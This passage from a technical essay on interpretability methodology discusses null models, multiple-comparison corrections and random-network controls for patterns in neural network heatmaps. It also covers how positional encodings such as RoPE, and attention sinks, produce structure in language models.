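| left half dark, right half bright | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| columns alternately dark and bright | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| chequerboard | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The alternating columns are perfectly regular, yet the usual version of Moran's I gives them a score of zero, because the similar neighbours above and below cancel the dissimilar ones on either side. The statistic also requires axes with a meaningful order, so it isn't meaningful for neurons that are numbered arbitrarily.

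For repeating stripes, the power spectrum is more informative. It breaks a row of numbers into waves and gives the squared amplitude of each. In a row of independent random numbers, all wavelengths have the same power on average, while regular stripes produce a peak at their wavelength.

As with wavelet coefficients, however, a pattern with only one scale can produce a second peak. A row that repeats four bright cells and four dark cells has 85% of its variance at a wavelength of 8 cells and 15% at 2.67 cells. The shorter wave gives the stripes their sharp edges.

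### Choosing the right null

A p-value only shows that the real heatmap differs from the null data. What this difference means depends on how the null data were made, since each method preserves some properties of the heatmap and destroys others.

| null data | what stays the same | question |
|---|---|---|
| shuffle all the cells | the set of values | Is there any arrangement at all? |
| shuffle the cells within each row | the values in each row | Does position along the row matter? |
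| shuffle the order of whole rows | the contents of each row | Are neighbouring rows alike? |
| slide each row sideways by a random amount, wrapping around at the end | the pattern within each row, up to the join | Do the patterns line up between rows? |
| randomise the phases of the waves in each row | the power spectrum of each row | Is there structure that the spectrum doesn't capture, such as sharp edges? |
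| simulate smooth noise | the correlation between neighbours | Does a wavelength stand out more than smoothness explains? |

A test that shuffles the order of a heatmap's rows can't detect perfect vertical stripes. The rows are all identical, so shuffling them changes nothing, every null value equals the real one, and the p-value is 1.

Phase-randomised surrogates can fail in the same way. Phase randomisation splits the row into a sum of waves, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds the waves up again. Stripes that repeat along the whole row survive as a wave with the same spacing, so these surrogates can't show whether the row is periodic. They can show that the stripes have sharp edges or occur in only one part of the row. The values in a surrogate also tend towards a normal distribution, so a row with a few extreme weights may differ from its surrogates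 for that reason alone.

Shuffling all the cells has the opposite weakness, because almost any real heatmap will differ from the result. In a language model's attention pattern, the causal mask leaves an empty triangle. Shuffling all the cells would move values into it, so the test would detect the mask. It is better to shuffle each row only among the positions that the token can attend to. If a head spreads its attention equally over those positions, this shuffle would leave its heatmap unchanged, and the test would correctly find no pattern.

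Li and colleagues' 2024 paper has a similar example from regression. The model was correct, but unevenly spread input data gave the plot of its errors a triangular shape. That shape usually means that the errors vary more for some predictions than for others, and a conventional test wrongly detected such a difference, with a p-value of 0.046. The null plots used the same input data and had triangles too, so the real plot did not stand out.

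All of these nulls rearrange or imitate the numbers in one network. A null that involves an untrained network instead tests whether training produced the pattern.

### Why principal components look like waves

The previous section showed that the principal components of smoothed noise on a ring are waves. The same happens in an ordinary row whenever correlations fall off smoothly with distance.

An example dataset has many rows of 128 random numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Numbers d columns apart have a correlation of 0.9^d, which is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 two columns apart and 0.35 ten columns apart. The matrix C holds these correlations, with Cᵢⱼ = 0.9^|i−j|. A principal component is a pattern v that C only rescales, so Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along that component.

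The inverse of C has the same components, with 1/λ in place of λ, and it is easier to work with because each row has at most three nonzero entries. Away from the ends, the equation for the component's value at column i is

[1.81vᵢ − 0.9(vᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ₊₁)] / 0.19 = vᵢ/λ

where 1.81 is 1 + 0.9² and 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Now try a wave, vᵢ = cos(ωi + φ), where ω sets the frequency and φ shifts the wave sideways. The two neighbours of any point on such a wave add up to 2cos(ω) times the value at that point. Substituting this makes vᵢ cancel, which leaves

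λ = 0.19 / (1.81 − 1.8 cos ω).

The wave therefore solves the equation at every column away from the ends. The variance λ falls steadily as the frequency rises, from a limit of 19 for very long waves to 0.053 for the fastest alternation, so sorting the components by variance also sorts them by frequency. The equations at the two ends of the row determine which 128 frequencies are allowed:

| component | wavelength in columns | share of the variance |
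|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 146 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 97 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 72 | 8.8% |
| 128 | about 2 | 0.04% |

The first component is a single broad hump, the second is positive in one half of the row and negative in the other, and each later one adds another half-wave. The only length scale in the data is set by the correlation, which falls to about 37% after 9.5 columns, so nothing in the data has a length of 293, 146 or 97 columns.

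Novembre and Stephens demonstrated this effect in 2008 for maps of human genetic variation, and Shinn's phantom oscillations arise in the same way.

Smooth noise is a better comparison here than shuffled cells. With enough rows, every component of shuffled data has a variance close to 1, so a first component with a variance of 18 would look extraordinary. Each row of simulated smooth noise starts with a draw from a standard normal distribution, and each later number is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.436 times a fresh draw. If the real components have the same wavelengths and variances as the simulated ones, they show only that neighbouring numbers are similar. A fast wave with more variance than the slower ones, like the even-odd split in the nuclear physics network, would be harder to explain by smoothness alone.

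### Testing many patterns, or choosing one after looking

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and computed the principal components of its activations in each layer. In a grid of layers and components, they coloured each cell whose component correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. Some cells were coloured even though the network had learned nothing. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and do not expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

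A grid of 12 layers by 50 components has 600 cells, so at a threshold of 0.05 about 30 would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/600, or 1/12,000. A Monte Carlo test needs at least 11,999 null draws to reach that. It takes less computation to record the largest statistic in the whole grid for each null draw and compare the real grid's largest value with those, because 999 draws are then plenty. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni, and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant cells.

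The number of tests is harder to see when someone looks at a heatmap first and then tests its most striking pattern. For example, the power spectrum of a row of 128 independent normal random numbers has 63 wavelengths, excluding the constant and the fastest alternation. The chance that the power at any given wavelength exceeds three times the average is e⁻³, or about 5%. A peak that high would be modest evidence of a real pattern if the researcher had named the wavelength in advance. But 96% of such random rows have a peak that high at some wavelength, and the tallest peak is typically 4.7 times the average. A researcher who picks the tallest peak needs it to be about 7.1 times the average for a p-value of 0.05.

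Buja and colleagues describe the same mistake with clusters, where an analyst sees two groups in a plot and "confirms" them with a test for a difference between the groups. A lineup avoids this because viewers can respond to any feature in any of the plots, null or real. An analyst who uses a formula instead can avoid it by repeating the whole search on every null draw. The nullabor documentation does this for a plot of wasp data that an algorithm had rotated to separate the groups as well as possible. For each null plot, it shuffles the group labels and runs the algorithm again, so the null data are also rotated to separate their groups as well as possible.

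Null plots should be selected in the same way as the real heatmap. If someone looked through 144 attention heads and kept the one with the clearest stripes, each null plot should be the one with the clearest stripes out of 144 null heatmaps. Alternatively, they can choose the pattern in one network and test for it in another trained from a different random start.

### An unexplained pattern of bands

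In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) report a pattern that would be a good candidate for such tests. They trained a small network with 128 hidden neurons to decide whether a string of 128 zeros and ones contains four ones in a row. It was 99% accurate on new strings. They then computed the correlation between every pair of columns in the first layer's weights, where each column holds the weights from one input position to all the neurons.

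The heatmap of these correlations had the expected strong diagonal, but also regular bands far from it. Adler and colleagues had not expected distant positions to be related. Their "best guess" is that once a neuron has a run of four positive weights, the next run tends to appear on a different neuron. Each neuron would then alternate between stretches of about four positions where a run is more likely and about four where it is less likely. They present the bands as a side observation and don't test this explanation.

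The axes are input positions, so their order is meaningful. Chance is also unlikely to explain long regular bands. If the weights were independent, correlations between columns of 128 numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. Around 400 of the 8,128 pairs would have correlations beyond ±0.17, but those pairs would be scattered. One test for bands is r(d), the average correlation between columns d places apart. Averaging the 64 pairs at a distance of 64 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.011, so even faint bands should be measurable. If the guess is right, r(d) should be high at distances of 8, 16 and 24 and low at 4, 12 and 20.

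It is less clear that the guess can explain why the bands don't fade. All the 1s in a training string lie within eight neighbouring positions, so inputs eight or more places apart are never on together. Any relation between distant columns probably has to build up through the positions between them, and small irregularities would add up. If runs and gaps averaged four columns each, and gap lengths had a standard deviation of one column, the bands would have less than 5% of their initial strength after ten repeats, or 80 columns. For the bands to keep about four fifths of their strength, only about one gap in sixteen could be wrong by a column. Adler and colleagues report that most positive runs are exactly four long, but not how much the gaps vary, which anyone with the weights could measure.

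We could test this with a null made by cutting each neuron's row of weights into pieces, each a positive run and the gap after it, and shuffling the pieces within the row. This preserves the lengths of all the runs and gaps but destroys any longer-range order. If the shuffled rows have equally strong bands at distances beyond 32 columns, the local rule is enough to explain them. If the real bands are stronger, something else aligns distant runs. For example, runs might start only at certain positions shared by many neurons, in which case a short gap would tend to follow a long one. Phase-randomised rows would not work for this test, because they would largely preserve the bands.

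The neurons also need separating into two groups, which the correlation matrix combines. The runs of four are in neurons that push the output towards "yes", and the guess concerns only these. In neurons that push towards "no", positive and negative weights alternate one by one, which would produce bands with a period of 2.

Even a clear period of 8 could come from either the length of the runs or the size of the window, because a run of four plus a gap of four is as long as the eight-position window that contains the ones in each training string. Training new networks with a ten-position window would distinguish these explanations. The period should stay at 8 if the run length sets it and move towards 10 if the window does. New networks would also let researchers choose a statistic before looking for bands, whereas the original bands were noticed first. The networks take little compute to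 train, and Adler and colleagues trained 50 on this task for another experiment.

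## Comparing with networks that did not learn the task

A pattern can be too regular to be chance and still be unrelated to the task the network learned. It can come from the network's design, from the inputs, or from effects of training that would appear whatever the task was. Researchers tell these causes apart by comparing the network with control networks, which are built like it but lack the learning or the component that is supposed to cause the pattern.

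| control | what stays the same | what it means if the pattern is still there |
|---|---|---|
| same design, random weights | architecture and inputs | It doesn't need training. |
| one block reset to random weights | what the other blocks learned | It doesn't depend on what that block learned. |
| activations rotated at random | all the information in the activations | It doesn't belong to individual neurons. |
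| training on random labels | architecture, inputs and training procedure | It doesn't depend on how the labels relate to the inputs. |
| early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | the starting weights and the first part of training | It doesn't depend on anything learned later. |
| new training run from another random start | everything except the starting weights | It isn't an accident of one run. |

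A learned feature should reappear in a new training run, but so should a pattern caused by the architecture, so repeating the training can't replace the other controls.

Random weights can be the values the network had before training, or new values drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Matched values are usually better for comparing heatmaps, because training changes the overall size of the weights.

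*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) resets one layer to its initial values, new random values or values from a checkpoint, and measures the network's performance without retraining. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training. If resetting layer 5 destroys a pattern in layer 9, layer 5 may have produced the pattern, or the reset may have disrupted all the layers after it.

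In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer to test whether visual concepts belong to individual units. After rotation, fewer concepts matched one of the layer's 256 units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found no such drop in networks without an activation function at the layer being tested. This fits the earlier point that ReLU makes individual neurons meaningful, but these networks also had far fewer matching units before rotation, which left less room for a drop.

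Rotating the activations is not a useful control for a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. A probe computes w·x, where x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights. For any rotation Q, (Qw)·(Qx) equals w·x, so a probe with weights Qw works equally well on the rotated activations.

Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, compared weight heatmaps from two ways of training the same small network. Networks given extra guidance about where to direct their attention had larger weights in several rows of one matrix. The researchers trained five networks of each kind to check that such differences didn't come from the random starts. Five of each can be enough. If a measure of the pattern is higher in all five networks of one kind than in all five of the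 other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/252, since there are 252 ways to choose five networks from ten.

Comparisons with random-weight networks became well known through work on saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. This changed maps made from plain gradients but hardly changed those made by guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients and produced maps resembling the output of an edge detector. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that when an image contains a single object, even a random network's map may highlight it. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of an image was missing, its guided-backpropagation maps differed from those of a random network. Binder, Weber and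 colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise do very well on the randomisation test, and that randomising only the top layers preserves much of the structure from the lower layers.

### What a probe can find in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and later revised, found "significant" correlations with sentiment in a random BERT, but a correction for multiple comparisons removes them. The paper also reports a result that does not depend on running many tests. A linear probe trained on the random network's activations classified reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance, including reviews it was not trained on.

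The probe succeeds because the activations contain the information it needs. BERT gives each token its own vector, and these vectors differ even when they are random. Suppose "wonderful" gets (1, 2) and "awful" gets (2, 1). A probe with weights (−1, 1) scores them at +1 and −1. Averaging the vectors over a review preserves some information about which words it contained, and random layers don't erase all of it. The probe can therefore learn which words go with good reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

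Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network computes. The study also trained probes on 100 re-initialised copies of each network and used the Monte Carlo p-value from the previous section, with the random networks as the null draws. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The threshold was 0.05, so for each layer at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

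For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers contain the information too, but much of it is already available from the token vectors.

The third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the blocks after them. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the last random block explained about 38%. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. The difference was clear by the final layers, where the z-score was about 25 because the random networks varied so little. The geography in the token vectors is also learned, so this control measures only what the later blocks add.

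### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary entries latents and often interpret them as the features of the original network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model read examples of text that activated it, wrote an explanation, and used that explanation to judge whether the right words had been highlighted in other examples. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

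In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The randomised versions still gave each token the same vector every time it occurred. When the researchers ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, its score fell almost to the level of guessing. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the same token always gets the same vector.

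Examples of the latents support this. One latent from a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's explanation was that this latent responded to people or entities with authority. A latent from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but latents in the randomised models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The trained models also had some latents with both high entropy and good explanations, which the average explanation score does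 not show.

The result is weaker for small models, where the randomised versions had relatively low scores. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that the method has found anything extra in a trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed up by restricting the autoencoder instead of randomising the language model. They kept some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest:

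| measure | restricted | fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| share of the activations' variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| quality of the explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these restrictions lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction is at least 0.8. Each direction can therefore have a learned component of up to 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is large compared with the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Good scores under this restriction therefore don't show that learned directions are unimportant. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only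 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which Heap and colleagues mainly used, recovered 43%.

### Stripes that depend on the architecture

Comparing a trained network with random weights isn't always enough to explain a pattern. For example, many image classifiers have horizontal bands in their last layers. The weights of an untrained network are independent random numbers and have no bands, so training plays a part in producing them, but this comparison doesn't explain what the bands are for.

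Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, investigated the bands with a simple classifier that they trained on 1.2 million photographs. After the last convolution, the network averages each channel over the whole image, which leaves 512 numbers for the final classification step. It reliably developed horizontal bands. The researchers then trained new versions with one change each:

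| change | result |
|---|---|
| photographs rotated by 90 degrees | The bands became vertical. |
| no averaging after the last convolution | The bands disappeared. |
| averaging along each row only | The bands disappeared from the last layer, but the layer before it had clear ones. |

They suggest that the network learns the bands to preserve information about vertical position that averaging would destroy. For example, a column of four pixels with sky (1) above ground (0) has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 from top to bottom. Its average is 0.5, and so is the average of the same column upside down. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one above it gives 0, 1, 0 for the upright column and 0, −1, 0 for the inverted one. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the averages become 1/3 and 0, and the network can distinguish the two columns. Photographs differ more consistently between top and bottom than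 between left and right, which would explain why the bands are horizontal and why they turn with the photographs.

Petrov and colleagues repeated the main experiments on three standard classifiers. Rotating the photographs turned the bands in all three. Removing the averaging step eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. The row-only experiment is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because one of the layers still had clear bands even though averaging along rows preserves vertical position, just as having no averaging does. There is strong evidence that the bands depend on both the orientation of the photographs and the architecture, but the account of their purpose is incomplete.

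### Waves that come from the images

If a network trained on random labels has a regular pattern in its weights, the pattern must come from the images, the architecture or the training procedure. Maennel and colleagues found that first-layer filters trained this way line up with the principal components of small image patches. They also proved that this happens, on average, in a simplified case where the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the starting weights have no preferred direction.

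The proof uses symmetry. Flipping the sign of every input along one principal component of the data gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original, and flipping the starting weights along the same component gives equally likely starting weights. The first layer uses the inputs only through the products w·x, which don't change when both w and x are flipped. The random labels are independent of the inputs, so the flip doesn't affect them. Training therefore runs exactly as before and ends with the same weights, flipped along that component.

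A trained filter is therefore as likely to have the component w₁ as −w₁, whatever its other components are. If w₂ is its component along a second principal component, the average of w₁w₂ must equal the average of −w₁w₂, so it must be zero. The filters' components along different principal components of the data are thus uncorrelated. This means that the filters have the same principal components as the data, and training can change only how much the filters vary along each one.

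The proof doesn't cover real labels, because real labels depend on the inputs and a flip would change that relationship. But in experiments, the filters also lined up with the data under real labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest that this is because a 3 by 3 pixel patch reveals almost nothing about the label of the whole image. To make the alignment visible, they pooled 4,480 filters from 70 networks trained on random labels. The main components of these filters resembled individual components of the image patches or mixtures of two.

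The principal components of image patches include smooth waves of several wavelengths, for the reason given in the previous section, so the filters' principal components do too. A heatmap of these components would seem to show multi-resolution features even if the labels were random and there was no task to learn.

Patterns like these can still be useful. Maennel and colleagues built starting filters for the three convolutional layers of a small network from the statistics of the images, without using labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, the network reached a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

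### What exploratory work can claim

One could object that these controls are too demanding for exploratory work. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries. Cells, for example, were discovered many decades before doctors could use white blood cell counts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Weight banding supports the objection too, since a member of the team discovered the bands by accident and thought they were a bug, and the controlled experiments came later.

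Researchers doing exploratory work can report that a layer shows a pattern when drawn in a particular way, how many layers and networks they looked through, and which explanations seem worth testing. For example, they can reasonably write, "The last layer has horizontal bands, perhaps because of the averaging step." However they found the pattern, they need controls to claim that "the last layer has learned to detect horizontal structure", because that is a claim about cause and function.

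Researchers can include some controls from the start because they require no new training. These include rotating the activations, resetting a block, and drawing the same heatmap for a network with random weights. Training on random labels or with a changed architecture takes as much compute as training the original network, which may be impossible for a large model. Researchers can run the control on a smaller model instead, but they should limit the causal claim to that model until they have evidence that the larger one behaves the same way.

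## Separating position from content in language models

Comparison with a randomly weighted network can show that a pattern needed training, but a trained pattern may still depend only on each token's position and not on the text's content. Language models are especially prone to this because most of them encode position as a set of waves.

### The waves built into the encodings

The sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues adds a fixed list of d numbers to the embedding of each token. The list for position t consists of d/2 pairs:

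sin(ωₖt), cos(ωₖt), where ωₖ = 10,000^(−2(k−1)/d) and k runs from 1 to d/2

In a heatmap of these lists, with one row per position, the stripes widen steadily from one side to the other. This pattern comes directly from the formula, although it looks like features at many resolutions.

RoPE normally uses the same frequencies in a different way. It treats each pair of query coordinates (x, y) as an arrow and, for a token at position m, turns the arrow by the angle mωₖ:

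(x, y) → (x cos mωₖ − y sin mωₖ, x sin mωₖ + y cos mωₖ)

It turns the keys in the same way. The k-th pair completes a full turn every 2π/ωₖ tokens, which is its wavelength. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, and each wavelength is 10,000^(1/64), or about 1.155, times the one before:

| pair | wavelength in tokens | turns within 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 17 | 63 | 65 |
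| 33 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 49 | 6,283 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 54,410 | 0.075 |

The attention score is the product of the turned query and the turned key. For two arrows, the product is the length of one times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. Let the k-th pair have length aₖ and angle αₖ in the query, and length bₖ and angle βₖ in the key. For a query at position m and a key at position n,

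score = (1/√d) Σₖ aₖbₖ cos(ωₖ(m − n) + αₖ − βₖ).

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) write the score as the same sum over pairs. For a given query and key, the score is therefore a sum of 64 waves that vary with the distance between the tokens. Training can change the height of each wave and shift it sideways, but the wavelengths are fixed. If the queries and keys are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, each wave contributes 1/64 of the score's variance on average, and there are 16 waves for every tenfold increase in wavelength. An untrained head therefore has structure at every scale from 6 to 54,000 tokens.

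These waves are visible in an attention map only to the extent that the keys resemble each other, for example because they share a large average or because the text repeats a word. Each column belongs to a different token with its own key, so the heights and shifts of the waves vary from column to column. If the keys have nothing in common, each row of scores looks like noise. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that this mixture of distance and content makes it difficult to isolate a purely positional factor in RoPE scores.

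The sinusoidal encoding leaves the network more freedom than RoPE does. It enters before the query and key weights, so training can mix its waves or suppress them. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that RoPE applies its rotation after those weights. The same wavelengths therefore appear in every head of every layer that uses RoPE.

Barbero and colleagues found that RoPE makes attention fade with distance when queries and keys are identical lists of ones. With independent random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, so the common claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance does not hold in general. A diagonal that fades with distance may therefore be something the network learned, although it would still reflect position.

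### Bands in queries and keys

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each rotating pair in Gemma 7B, a language model whose heads have 128 pairs. In every layer, the slowest pairs were the longest on average, which produces bright bands at the slow end of a heatmap of queries or keys. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern.

The slow bands probably show the model matching content regardless of distance, rather than tracking long-range structure. The slowest pair in the table above turns by only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so it hardly distinguishes near tokens from far ones. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses the slow pairs to match content. To test this, they trained new models with 2 billion parameters and left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia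 text, so the models did not need the slow rotations.

Position matters most in the fast pairs. Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer relied on them heavily. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words were. A head can attend to the previous token if every key has the same arrow and every query has that arrow turned back by one step. The rotation then lines up each query with the key one place earlier. In the fastest pair, the key two places earlier is already off by one radian, or 57 degrees. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces diagonal stripes in attention maps mainly to the high and medium frequencies.

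Some heads use both position and content, so it would be wrong to call them either position heads or content heads. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. Its keys have activity in the fast pairs and a strong band in the slow ones.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied the same bands in other models. They call a coordinate massive if its size over the whole text is more than five times the average for its head. They found massive coordinates at similar places in the queries and keys of many heads. The bands appeared in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other models with RoPE, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use it. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't establish that RoPE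 causes the bands.

Rotation alone cannot create the bands, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. More plausibly, RoPE gives the slow pairs a special role and training then enlarges them. Jin and colleagues also conclude that the bands form during training. They found one cluster in the first half of each head's coordinates and a matching one in the second half, because common software pairs coordinate 1 with coordinate 65, 2 with 66, and so on. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake one group of frequencies for two separate features.

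When Jin and colleagues replaced the massive values in Llama3-8B with an average, the model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 4.0% on school mathematics problems, but only from 99.4% to 88.2% on factual questions about cities. They conclude that the model uses the massive values to understand the given text rather than to recall facts. However, its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The altered model may have stopped giving usable answers on some tasks, which would make the difference between tasks harder to interpret.

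### The bright column at the first token

Many attention maps have a bright vertical stripe at the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink at a token if that token receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention from itself and all later tokens. They changed the input or the attention of Llama-3.2-3B in several ways, using texts of 64 tokens. The input to such models normally starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

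| condition | heads with a sink at the 1st token | heads with a sink at the 16th token |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 99% | 0% |
| BOS token swapped with the 16th token | 89% | 43% |
| no BOS token | 92% | 0.1% |
| no BOS token, first key rotated as if at a random later position | 91% | – |
| no BOS token, 16th token forced to attend only to itself | 88% | 74% |

Changing the RoPE position of the first key made almost no difference to the attention sink, but forcing another token to attend only to itself created a second sink. The causal mask always restricts the first token in this way, so its attention output comes from its own value vector alone, while later tokens receive a blend of value vectors. Kiya and colleagues argue that this lack of blending contributes to the sink and to the very large activations that accompany it.

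The effect varies between models. Without a BOS token, only 3% of the heads in Mistral-7B had a sink at the first position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) replaced the BOS token in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token, and the sink at that position disappeared. They conclude that sinks belong to a token rather than a position. The results for the 3B model contradict this as a general rule, but the two teams used different models and first tokens, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

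Under either account, the stripe does not show that the first word is important to the meaning. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to identify which of four topics a text was about, and the probes did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues instead that sinks help prevent too much mixing between tokens.

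Like any outlier, the stripe makes the other cells look almost the same colour. One can leave out the first column and divide what remains of each row by its sum, as long as one mentions both steps in the caption.

### Encodings that the network learns

GPT-2 learns a list of 768 numbers for each of 1,024 positions and adds the list for each token's position to that token's embedding. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) plots the first three principal components of these lists, which form a helix. In the smallest GPT-2, the three components explained about 90% of the variance. All but the largest of nine GPT-2 models had a clear helix. The plots leave out position 0, which is always an outlier.

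The helical shape is better evidence of structure than the 90% figure, because smooth noise also has wave-shaped principal components. If the vector for each position were the previous vector plus fresh random noise, three components would hold about 83% of the variance, but their waves would have different lengths. A helix needs two waves of equal length, offset by a quarter of a wavelength, and a steady drift.

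The helix is learned in training, but it exists before the trained model processes any input, so it can't represent the content of a text. It may help the model find tokens at a fixed distance. Moving a fixed number of positions along a helix is always the same rotation plus the same shift, so one set of weights could implement "look back three tokens" anywhere in the text. A commenter on the post suggested this explanation, but nobody tested it there.

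A learned encoding also looks different from a sinusoidal one when plotted directly. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a model with 89 million parameters on children's stories. Neighbouring positions acquired similar values in many coordinates, which produced streaks along the position axis. Neighbouring coordinates had no apparent correlation, as expected, since their order is arbitrary.

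The waves in learned encodings could be a response to the structure of language, such as the typical lengths of phrases and paragraphs. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, examined this idea by computing the cosine similarity between position vectors as a function of distance:

| model family | training text | pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | web pages | regular oscillations |
| OPT | general text | oscillations like GPT-2's at 350 million parameters, but not at 125 million or in the larger models |
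| Galactica | academic papers | oscillations in the smaller models, closer to a simple decline at 6.7 billion |
| CodeParrot | Python code | oscillations that differ from GPT-2's and change with model size |

The oscillations peak at different distances in different models, even between sizes of the same model. If they matched levels of structure in text, models trained on similar text should have peaks at similar distances. Luo and Love also compared copies of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles with the tokens in forward, reversed or permuted order. All three developed a weak decline in similarity over about 450 tokens, unlike a randomly initialised model, so the decline doesn't require normal word order. Luo and Love conclude that the oscillations are unlikely to capture the hierarchical structure of text, and leave open whether they are useful or accidental.

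The starting values of the position vectors also matter. In *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a Sudoku-like puzzle, in which each of four symbols may appear only once in every row and column of a 4 by 4 grid. Each network received the 16 cells as a single line, so it had to learn which cells shared a row or column. The networks differed only in σ, the spread of the random numbers used as starting values for the position vectors.

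| σ | accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 38% |

All the networks learned the training puzzles. Those with small starting values (low σ) learned position vectors that resembled the true grid, while those with large starting values mostly memorised the answers. For comparison, a network with the correct two-dimensional encoding built in reached 98% accuracy. Across σ values, the distance between the learned and true layouts had a rank correlation of −0.98 with accuracy. This doesn't prove that a better layout improved accuracy, since σ could affect both separately.

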